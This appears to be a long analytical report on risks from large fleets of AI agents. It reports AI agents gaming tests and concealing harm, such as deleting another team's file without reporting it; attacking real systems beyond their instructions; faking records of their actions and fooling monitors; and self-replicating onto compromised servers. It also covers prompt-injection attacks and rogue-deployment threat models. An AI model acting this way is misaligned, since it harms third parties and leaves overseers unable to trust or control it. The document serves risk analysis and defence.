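Copies of one model have the same parameters and usually the same harness, so a confusing form that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. This limits the benefit of giving each task to several copies. If an agent fails at 20% of its tasks, three copies with unrelated errors would all fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), but the rate is likely to be higher when they share the same weaknesses.

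The table shows what happens if some failures come from tasks the model always gets wrong and the rest occur independently at random. In the third row, for example, the model always fails on 10% of tasks and fails 11% of the time on the others.

| Share of failures from tasks the model always fails | All three copies fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| A quarter | 5.4% |
| Half | 10.1% |
| All | 20% |

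In practice, errors overlap a lot. In Lee and colleagues' search experiments, all eight attempts failed on 41% of the questions, compared with about 8% if the errors had been independent. On the expert questions, all eight failed on 49%, compared with an expected 10%. METR's data on GPT-5 had the same pattern.

One of Anthropic's incidents is more worrying. The fictional target of an exercise shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs.

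Shared errors make failures cluster in time, even if the average number stays the same. If the 50 serious errors a day were independent, the daily count would nearly always stay between about 30 and 70, and a support team could plan for it. But if a popular booking site rearranged its calendar and 2% of the active agents booked the wrong date, the fleet would make 50,000 errors in one day, as many as it would otherwise make in almost three years.

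One advantage of running copies of the same agent is that once the operator understands a fault, one update can correct it in every copy, which no employer can do with its staff.

Agents that work together can also pick up faults from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and no teammate had submitted anything yet, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

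Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

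In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. An operator that finds cheating in a team of agents should therefore probably delete it from the shared record rather than mark it as bad. Cheating is much less likely to spread this way in a fleet of personal agents with separate owners, as long as the agents don't read each other's work.

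### Planted instructions

The harness gives the model everything as one text, so the model itself has to distinguish its owner's instructions from information on a web page. Developers train it to do this, but it can make mistakes, which prompt injection exploits.

In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives the example of a stranger's email containing hidden text. The text instructs the owner's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker, and the owner may never read the email. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites a real flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, through which an attacker could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user doing anything.

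OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that an agent that can click and type whatever its owner can is a more attractive target for attackers than a chatbot. If the agent is persistent, an instruction planted in an email can also get into its notes. The agent may then act on the instruction weeks later, when the email is gone, or pass it on to another agent.

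OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which the attacker types to the model, and 97.13% of indirect ones, which are placed in something the model reads (figures from Cross). Indirect injections matter more for an agent that shops and reads email, and about one in 35 still worked.

Results for other models vary widely. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, includes results from contests in which people try to break models for prizes. In the November contest, about one in 330 attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the models behind OpenAI's dots, compared with one in nine against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At Terra's rate, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts.

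These percentages are averages over many different attacks, so they don't give the share of a fleet that one attack would hijack. Suppose 10,000 agents read the same product page. Because the copies are so alike, most planted texts would probably fool almost none of them and a few would fool a large share, even if the average were 287 victims, or 2.87%. Attackers can also practise on their own agent before they plant anything, whereas with human victims they would have to find a trick that works on many different people.

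Because a fleet's agents have different tasks, notes and permissions, even a good attack will fail on some of them. The operator can also notice the same strange text in thousands of sessions and block it across the fleet, which a lone user couldn't do.

Developers are making progress with training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find attacks on the company's other models. GPT-Red and a group of defending models train against each other, so both improve. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained with GPT-Red, failed a direct-injection test one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 had four months earlier. OpenAI still calls resistance to such attacks a "hard, open problem".

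Because no model resists every attack, the Frontier Model Forum recommends limits that hold even when an attack fools the model. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private information, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the theft. A design called CaMeL goes further by turning the owner's request into a small program and tracking where each piece of data came from, so text from a web page can't silently become a command.

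These limits make some agents much less useful than others. An agent that compares pushchairs can do without the owner's email, but one that chases an airline refund needs all three abilities, because it has to read the owner's correspondence and the airline's replies, and answer them. The operator can restrict it to writing to the airline's address, which keeps most of the benefit in this case. Such a rule is harder to write for an agent that should deal with whatever comes up.

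Like the shops' detectors for agents, detectors that flag suspicious text raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 2.5 million agents each read 20 pages a day, and one page in a million contains an attack. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless page in a thousand would interrupt 50,000 errands a day to catch at most 50 attacks.

### Cheating and break-ins

Agents also misbehave without any attacker. Gray Swan tracks how often they cheat in 25 scenarios it describes as ordinary tasks. The cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing boundaries the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

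| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is too large for uncertainty of that size to explain, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

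Better models also cheat when tests are harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes cheated in hacking exercises, for example by searching the internet for the solution. More capable models did not cheat more or less than others. In one exercise that a configuration error had made impossible, a model tried and failed to get into the institute's own systems by running code on an outside service.

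Some agents have got into real systems. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model had instructions to retrieve a secret from a simulated target and had been told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

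Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it continue. An unreleased research model did stop when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it carried on with the attack most of the time.

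The largest incident involved agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test made contact through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Some put their own task at risk by running experiments to gain information for the others, and together they got further than any of them could have alone.

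Others have found smaller cases. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in another company's safety test probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff, without reaching private data. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports failed hacking attempts by agents that were apparently just looking for public statistics. This case is more relevant to everyday errands than the hacking exercises are, because the agents had no reason to hack anything.

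The test rates don't apply directly to ordinary use, because an agent can cheat only where there is a shortcut, and a restaurant booking rarely offers one. If a fleet handled five million errands a day and one in a hundred contained a shortcut, the agents would cheat 400 times a day at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate and about 31,000 times at Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The ranking of models probably carries over to ordinary use better than the rates themselves.

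Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave as they did in its incidents when nobody has asked them to carry out an attack, and its public products have safeguards that the tests lacked. Newer models also did better in a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, taking severely harmful actions about 30% of the time instead of 80%. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed the problem. They had never included an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real. Customers will give a fleet many tasks that no tester thought of, including some that are impossible as requested.

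### Approvals and monitors

The obvious safeguard is for the agent to ask its owner before each consequential action. If it took 20 such actions a day and each answer took 15 seconds, the owner would spend five minutes a day on approvals, which equals the whole net time saving in the earlier illustration of Muse's errands.

How soon people stop reading approval requests varies, and probably depends on how often "no" is the right answer. If one action in a million is a serious error, an owner who approves 20 actions a day would have to stay alert for more than a century, on average, to catch one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through such requests can create an illusion of oversight.

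Operators can ask owners for approval less often and choose better when to ask. Suppose a program flags the most suspicious one in a thousand of the fleet's 50 million daily actions, and these include half of the 50 errors. Each owner then gets a request about every 50 days, but only one request in 2,000 concerns a real error. The owner will probably approve that one too, unless the request makes the problem easy to see, for instance by showing that the payment goes to an account the owner has never used. Asking about every irreversible step still makes sense for large payments, because the owner has a reason to check them.

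Professional reviewers couldn't fill the gap. If one person can check 500 actions a day, checking the fleet's work would take 100,000 reviewers, about four times the number of workers whose output the fleet was estimated to match.

That leaves automatic monitoring, which works at this scale. Anthropic scanned its 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. But the July search left out a whole set of transcripts, so Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which took place in January, until August.

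A monitor that can block an action is much more useful than one that finds it months later. When Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its three main incidents, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the ones that protect users of its coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning afterwards missed Mythos 5's behaviour because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A monitor can therefore make the same error as the agent it watches, much as a second copy of the agent can. It should at least have access to the actions and their effects, and preferably run on a different model.

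Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 earlier cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But in the Hugging Face incident, agents researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and METR reports that they developed working techniques for faking a record of their actions. So an operator should keep its logs where the agents can't write to them.

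### Updates and outages

A faulty update can make serious errors much more frequent across the whole fleet. Suppose a new model version makes a serious error once in 10,000 actions instead of once in a million. If every agent gets the update at once, a fleet that takes 50 million actions a day will make about 5,000 serious errors on the first day, up from about 50 a day before.

Operators can avoid most of this by giving the update to a small group first. If that group is 1% of the fleet, its 25,000 agents take 500,000 actions a day and make about 50 serious errors, where the operator would expect one every two days. Even if owners report only a fraction of them, the fault should be obvious within a day. A smaller deterioration is much harder to see. If the error rate doubles to two per million actions, the test group makes one serious error a day, and the operator would need a few weeks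 to tell this from chance. Across the whole fleet, the same change adds 50 serious errors a day.

Faults can also come from changes outside the model, such as updates to the harness, the app connections or the shared software on the virtual machines. The websites the agents use change too, and their owners don't tell the operator in advance.

An outage stops every agent at the same time, including those people rely on to meet deadlines, and clearing the backlog after the restart can be harder than the outage itself. In the Muse illustration, an average of 52,000 agents run at once, so a two-hour outage would leave a backlog of 104,000 agent-hours. With 20% spare capacity, the operator would need ten hours to clear it. Unless the operator had ranked the jobs by urgency, agents due to check in for a flight at noon would wait behind agents that sort receipts.

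Interrupted jobs are also dangerous to repeat. An agent may have paid for the pushchair just before the failure but not yet stored the confirmation. When it restarts, its notes show an unpaid order, and it may pay again. A single agent would rarely stop at that moment, but when 52,000 stop together, some almost certainly will. To prevent double payments, the harness can record each payment attempt beforehand and have the agent check with the shop before trying again.

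### Ten thousand agents and one table

An agent can work correctly and still cause trouble because too many others do the same thing. If 10,000 people ask their agents to watch for a Friday table at a popular restaurant, and each agent checks once a minute, the booking site gets about 167 requests a second. When a table comes free, one agent gets it and the other 9,999 have used computing power for nothing. Their owners may respond by asking them to check every ten seconds.

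A small number of agents can produce a lot of traffic. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US and Canadian Government Sites* (2026) reports that agents looking for school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June. The department found no effect on its services. The data the agents wanted matched a question in a public test of AI research skills, and much of the traffic may therefore have come from repeated attempts at that question.

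An agent that books restaurant tables gives its owner a real advantage while only a few diners have one. Once everybody has one, the chance of getting a table is back where it started, because there are no more tables than before, and the restaurant's website is much busier. The time savings estimated for a single user therefore can't simply be multiplied by the number of users when they compete for the same thing, though they can be for most other errands, such as filing receipts.

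Copies of one model may also compete where people would not have. People looking for the best pushchair at about $220 would buy many different ones, but agents with the same model and the same reviews may mostly choose the same one, so that it sells out. The effect could be more serious with shares. If 100,000 agents read the same bad news and each decides to sell $500 of a company's stock, they put $50 million of orders on the market within seconds. If the company is small, most of them would sell at a much lower price than the one they based their decision on, and the fall could prompt more agents to sell.

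When 10,000 owners each have an agent trying to book the same restaurant table, the agents can send too many requests at once. Tests of single agents can't reveal this problem, because each agent's decision is reasonable by itself. Random delays would spread the requests out, and the restaurant could offer a waiting list or a lottery so that speed no longer matters. The operator could also have one program check for the table on behalf of all 10,000 owners. That would cut the traffic to almost nothing, but the operator would then have to decide which customer gets the table.

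## Could a hostile group, or the agents themselves, run a large fleet?

A hostile group with enough money could probably run thousands of agents today, but a fleet of millions would need more chips than most groups could rent or hide. There seems to be no public evidence of agents that have covered their own costs for long without human help. In tests, some agents can already copy themselves to another machine, but agents have done much worse at earning money and staying hidden.

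### Renting a commercial model

The easiest way for a hostile group to run a large fleet is to become a customer of an AI company. The group then gets the best models and needs no chips of its own. But the company receives every request the agents make, so it can refuse some of them, look for patterns and close accounts.

Models have become better at refusing. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had the same independent chance of success, a group that needed 100 answers would meet about 1,080 refusals from Astra and about 140 from Sol. It would probably meet fewer, because it could reuse wording that worked. But every refusal is also a warning to the company, and OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially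 high-risk.

Monitoring is harder when harmful requests look legitimate. Companies pay security firms to try to break into their systems, and a single step of such a test can look exactly like part of a real attack.

### Campaigns so far

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The agent also exaggerated what it had found, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic closed the accounts as it identified them.

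That is not much human work per target. At four to six decisions each, 3,000 targets would require 12,000 to 18,000 decisions. If each took ten minutes, one person could make them all in one to one and a half years. Checking would take additional time, and could easily take longer than the decisions.

Two other cases from 2025 had a similar division of labour. One criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. A propaganda business had Claude run more than 100 fake social media accounts, deciding when each one should comment, like or share. People set its clients' political aims, and none of the posts went viral.

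Anthropic found all three cases among its own customers, so the cases provide little evidence about groups that avoid detection or run their own models. The agents involved are also more than a year old.

### A network for $168

A December 2026 test gives a better idea of what current models could do for such a group. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models took over a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security than the one Claude Mythos Preview beat in April, and nobody had planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the quickest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

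At the median price, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, so the price of the model would hardly limit a criminal group, let alone a government. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. Thesis9 concludes that the result doesn't show that the public version could get into a real company.

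In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14 to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. Still, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

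### Running an open-weight model

A group that runs an open-weight model has no provider watching it and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. However, the group has to use a somewhat weaker model and find its own hardware.

The hardware for a small fleet is easy to get. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that the parameters of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. He also notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few.

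A large fleet is much harder to supply, because hostile agents that attack all day have an active share near 100%. At 2.5 agents per chip, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a thousand such agents need 400 chips, which rent for about $1.3 million a month at the price used earlier. A million need 400,000 chips and $1.3 billion a month, and a larger model would need more.

A criminal group might manage to run the smaller of these fleets. The larger one would be hard to hide, because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett warns that this could change as chips spread, and that smuggled chips may leave no records for investigators to follow. Some governments could build the larger fleet openly in their own data centres.

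Some hostile fleets can be idle most of the time. Ten thousand booking agents that hoard restaurant tables might each be active 1% of the time. They would need only 40 chips, or about $13 per agent per month, which a single resold table could cover. Their operator would have more trouble getting 10,000 accounts, telephone numbers and payment cards that the booking site doesn't link to each other. The supply of accounts is therefore likely to limit fraud and spam fleets before the supply of chips does.

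### Propaganda

Language models can be very persuasive in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Chatbots change people's views much more when the conversation is openly about the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. In one condition, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

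An open conversation can only shift people who agree to it, so the average shift across everyone the fleet contacts is 21 points times the share who agree. This exceeds the one-point effect of covert persuasion once about one person in twenty agrees to talk. A fleet that approaches strangers may well fall short of that share. If 1% agree, the average shift is 0.21 points.

Covert persuasion has a different problem, since it needs existing users who stay with the chatbot for weeks. A company with a popular assistant has such users, as would anyone who secretly gained control of the assistant, but most groups that have to attract their own users don't have them.

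Neither result shows how effective a fleet of fake accounts would be. Thousands of agents could make an opinion look popular by all posting it, which influences people differently from a conversation. The 2025 operation with 100 accounts shows that agents can do the posting, but not that the posts changed many people's opinions.

### A chain of five requirements

Rogue agents would have to do everything a hostile group does, but on their own. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, examines this possibility. Its argument amounts to five requirements. The agents must get access to a model's parameters (its weights), earn income, buy computing power, use the surplus to run more copies, and survive attempts to shut them down.

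METR found no decisive barrier to a population of thousands or even millions of human-equivalents. To illustrate the possible income, it calculated that capturing 5% of the existing market for email fraud against businesses would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority than others, with good reason. No single requirement looks impossible, but rogue agents would have to meet all five. If they had an independent 70% chance of meeting each one, they would meet all five only about 17% of the time. They would also start with far fewer chips than AI companies and their customers. A model that could build a large criminal business from nothing would probably pose serious risks earlier, either when used by people who already have money or inside the company that trained it.

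Anthropic and OpenAI have also reduced the role of autonomous replication in their safety policies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy once treated it as a reason for stronger safeguards, but that the 2026 version drops it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a model's release.

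*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimated that autonomous replication would require a time horizon of weeks, far beyond GPT-5's. The best models have since come much closer to that.

### Parameters or text files

Agents that run on an open-weight model meet the first requirement automatically. The best models are much better protected. Wiblin (2026), who summarised METR's later work inside AI companies, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require a second person's approval before anyone can access their models' weights.

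An agent may not need a model's parameters to copy itself. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, points out that a set of text files makes an OpenClaw agent distinct. These files total about 50 kilobytes, a twenty-millionth of the size of a large model. The agent only has to put them on another server and start the program there, and the copy runs on a commercial model.

Such an agent is easy to copy but depends on a model provider, which can recognise its requests and cut it off. It could switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, but the new model would often be weaker, and small differences in reliability matter in this job.

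### Earning a living

The evidence suggests that rogue agents would struggle most to earn money. In one test, METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access, and told it to make as much money as possible. According to Wiblin, it made nothing across four runs. Four days of constant work would have cost only $145 to $175 on the small model whose costs were estimated earlier, although Opus 4.7 is more expensive.

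*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives a name to agents that earn enough to pay for their own operation and copying, and describes today's agents as still dependent on people for computing power. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions many attempts to have agents fund themselves through prediction markets, gig work and new cryptocurrencies. Some reportedly succeed, but the essay warns that these reports are very hard to separate from hype.

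One forecaster had expected OpenClaw-like agents to spiral out of control within weeks or months, but later decided that this was probably wrong because the agents of early 2026 weren't autonomous enough yet. The forecaster still thought the agents didn't look very far from full autonomy. Another participant in the same discussion put the chance of serious harm from self-copying agents in 2026 below 20%, not counting scams that people start.

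Four runs with one model aren't enough to rule out agents making money. Current models are stronger, and METR's test presumably didn't allow crime, the main source of income in its 2024 argument. The result does fit METR's wider finding that agents are weakest when they lack quick, clear feedback on how they are doing.

### How fast could they multiply?

Suppose each agent earns r dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run, and that setting up another copy costs s dollars. A population of N agents then has a surplus of N(r − c) dollars an hour, enough for N(r − c)/s new copies. If defenders shut down a fraction d of the agents each hour, the population grows at the hourly rate

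g = (r − c)/s − d,

and doubles every ln 2 ÷ g hours.

The table's $100 setup cost for each new copy is a guess. The last column assumes that half of the agents are shut down within ten days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median time a company takes to detect an intruder.

| Surplus per agent | Doubling time without shutdowns | Doubling time with shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| $0.70 an hour | 4 days | 7 days |
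| $0.35 an hour | 8 days | 47 days |
| $0.10 an hour | 29 days | the population shrinks |

A single agent needs 20 doublings to become a million. That takes less than three months in the fastest case here, and more than two and a half years when the surplus is $0.35 and shutdowns are included. A modest fall in income or rise in shutdowns can turn rapid growth into decline, so it is possible to find no decisive barrier in theory and still doubt that a large population will appear.

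The surplus would also shrink as the population grew, because there are only so many people to defraud and so many jobs that an agent can do anonymously. For lawful work, rogue agents would compete with companies that use better models, buy chips more cheaply and can sign contracts. That competition pushes prices towards the companies' costs, which are probably lower than the rogue agents' costs. In crime, they would compete with people who run the same kinds of agents and have experience moving money.

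Hardware is the other limit on growth. Small providers don't always check who is renting their chips, and a few hundred chips spread over many accounts might escape notice, but the 400,000 needed to run a million constantly active agents would not. Rogue agents would also fall behind unless they could keep obtaining new models or train their own, since a stolen model doesn't improve when its maker releases a better one.

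### What self-replication tests measure

Instead of renting computing power, agents could steal it by breaking into other people's servers. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether a model can do this from start to finish. The agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its harness there, and get the copy to answer requests. The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own parameters, so they copied one of the Qwen models instead.

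| Model | Working copy produced |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took control of the server in every run, but usually failed to get the copied model working. Opus 4.6 mostly solved that problem. The smaller Qwen model needs one A100 chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

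Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction. The process might not keep going, because when each new copy of the larger Qwen model had to start the next attack itself, only two of 32 runs produced a working replica. At that rate, a copy would have to attack about 16 suitable servers to produce one working replica.

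Suitable servers would be hard to find. Air and colleagues gave each target server the necessary chips and one simple security hole, with no other defences, and told the agent where the servers were. On the real internet, few servers have chips that can run such a model, and the agent would have to find one it could reach and break into. The researchers think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. The tests also did not cover money or whether the agent could survive after a server's owner noticed it.

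*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey published a month later, still said that agents could not yet copy themselves to outside infrastructure. It relied on RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests that scored the necessary skills separately. The Palisade results show that this claim is too strong, although the targets were far easier than most real ones.

Most of these tests measure whether an agent can copy itself when told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether agents make more copies than a job requires. In one scenario, agents had to keep an online service fast while demand rose, and could add copies of themselves to do it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B both succeeded in all ten trials, but Claude made 20 copies in total and never exceeded the number required, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded it every time.

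More than half of the 21 models tested clearly tended to make too many copies in such situations. That could be expensive for an operator, but it is very different from trying to escape, since the agents were using a function of the system they had been given to manage. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, even though measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

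### Surviving a shutdown

An agent on an ordinary cloud server is easy to stop once someone has found it. The hosting company can switch off the server, the model provider can block its requests, and payment companies can freeze its money. *Personality Self-Replicators* also lists security holes in the agent's own software as a way to stop it. Each of these methods becomes less effective if the agent uses an open-weight model, cryptocurrency, and servers spread over many countries.

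Finding every copy is much harder than stopping one. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized the servers behind the Emotet malware, but within a year it was spreading again. People rebuilt Emotet, whereas rogue agents would have to rebuild their operation themselves. Barnett classifies the release of autonomous models as almost impossible to reverse.

But a population of agents can survive without being large. To avoid attention, agents would have to limit how many people they defraud and how many chips they rent, because fast growth leaves more bills, complaints and network traffic for investigators to follow. A small surviving group that is hard to eliminate therefore seems more likely than a hidden fleet of millions, at least while most chips remain in large data centres.

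### Unauthorised agents inside AI companies

An AI company already has the model and the chips, so agents working there could skip the hardest requirements. METR studied this in early 2026 with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that people neither know about nor have authorised. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the companies' own agents could launch a very small one and would have a reason to try.

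METR concluded that the agents couldn't hide a sizable deployment from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. They were good at engineering tasks where progress is easy to check, but weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

METR had in mind agents that might seek extra computing power to help them complete a hard task, or appear to have completed it. Agents often deceived people or overstepped their limits for the same purposes. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

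A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of a hostile model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR expected a model to find this much harder than the researcher did, because a model had to do most of its hard thinking in writing.

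METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face have since shown that a large group can cooperate on something nobody authorised. But OpenAI supplied their computing power, so the attack does not show that agents could support themselves.
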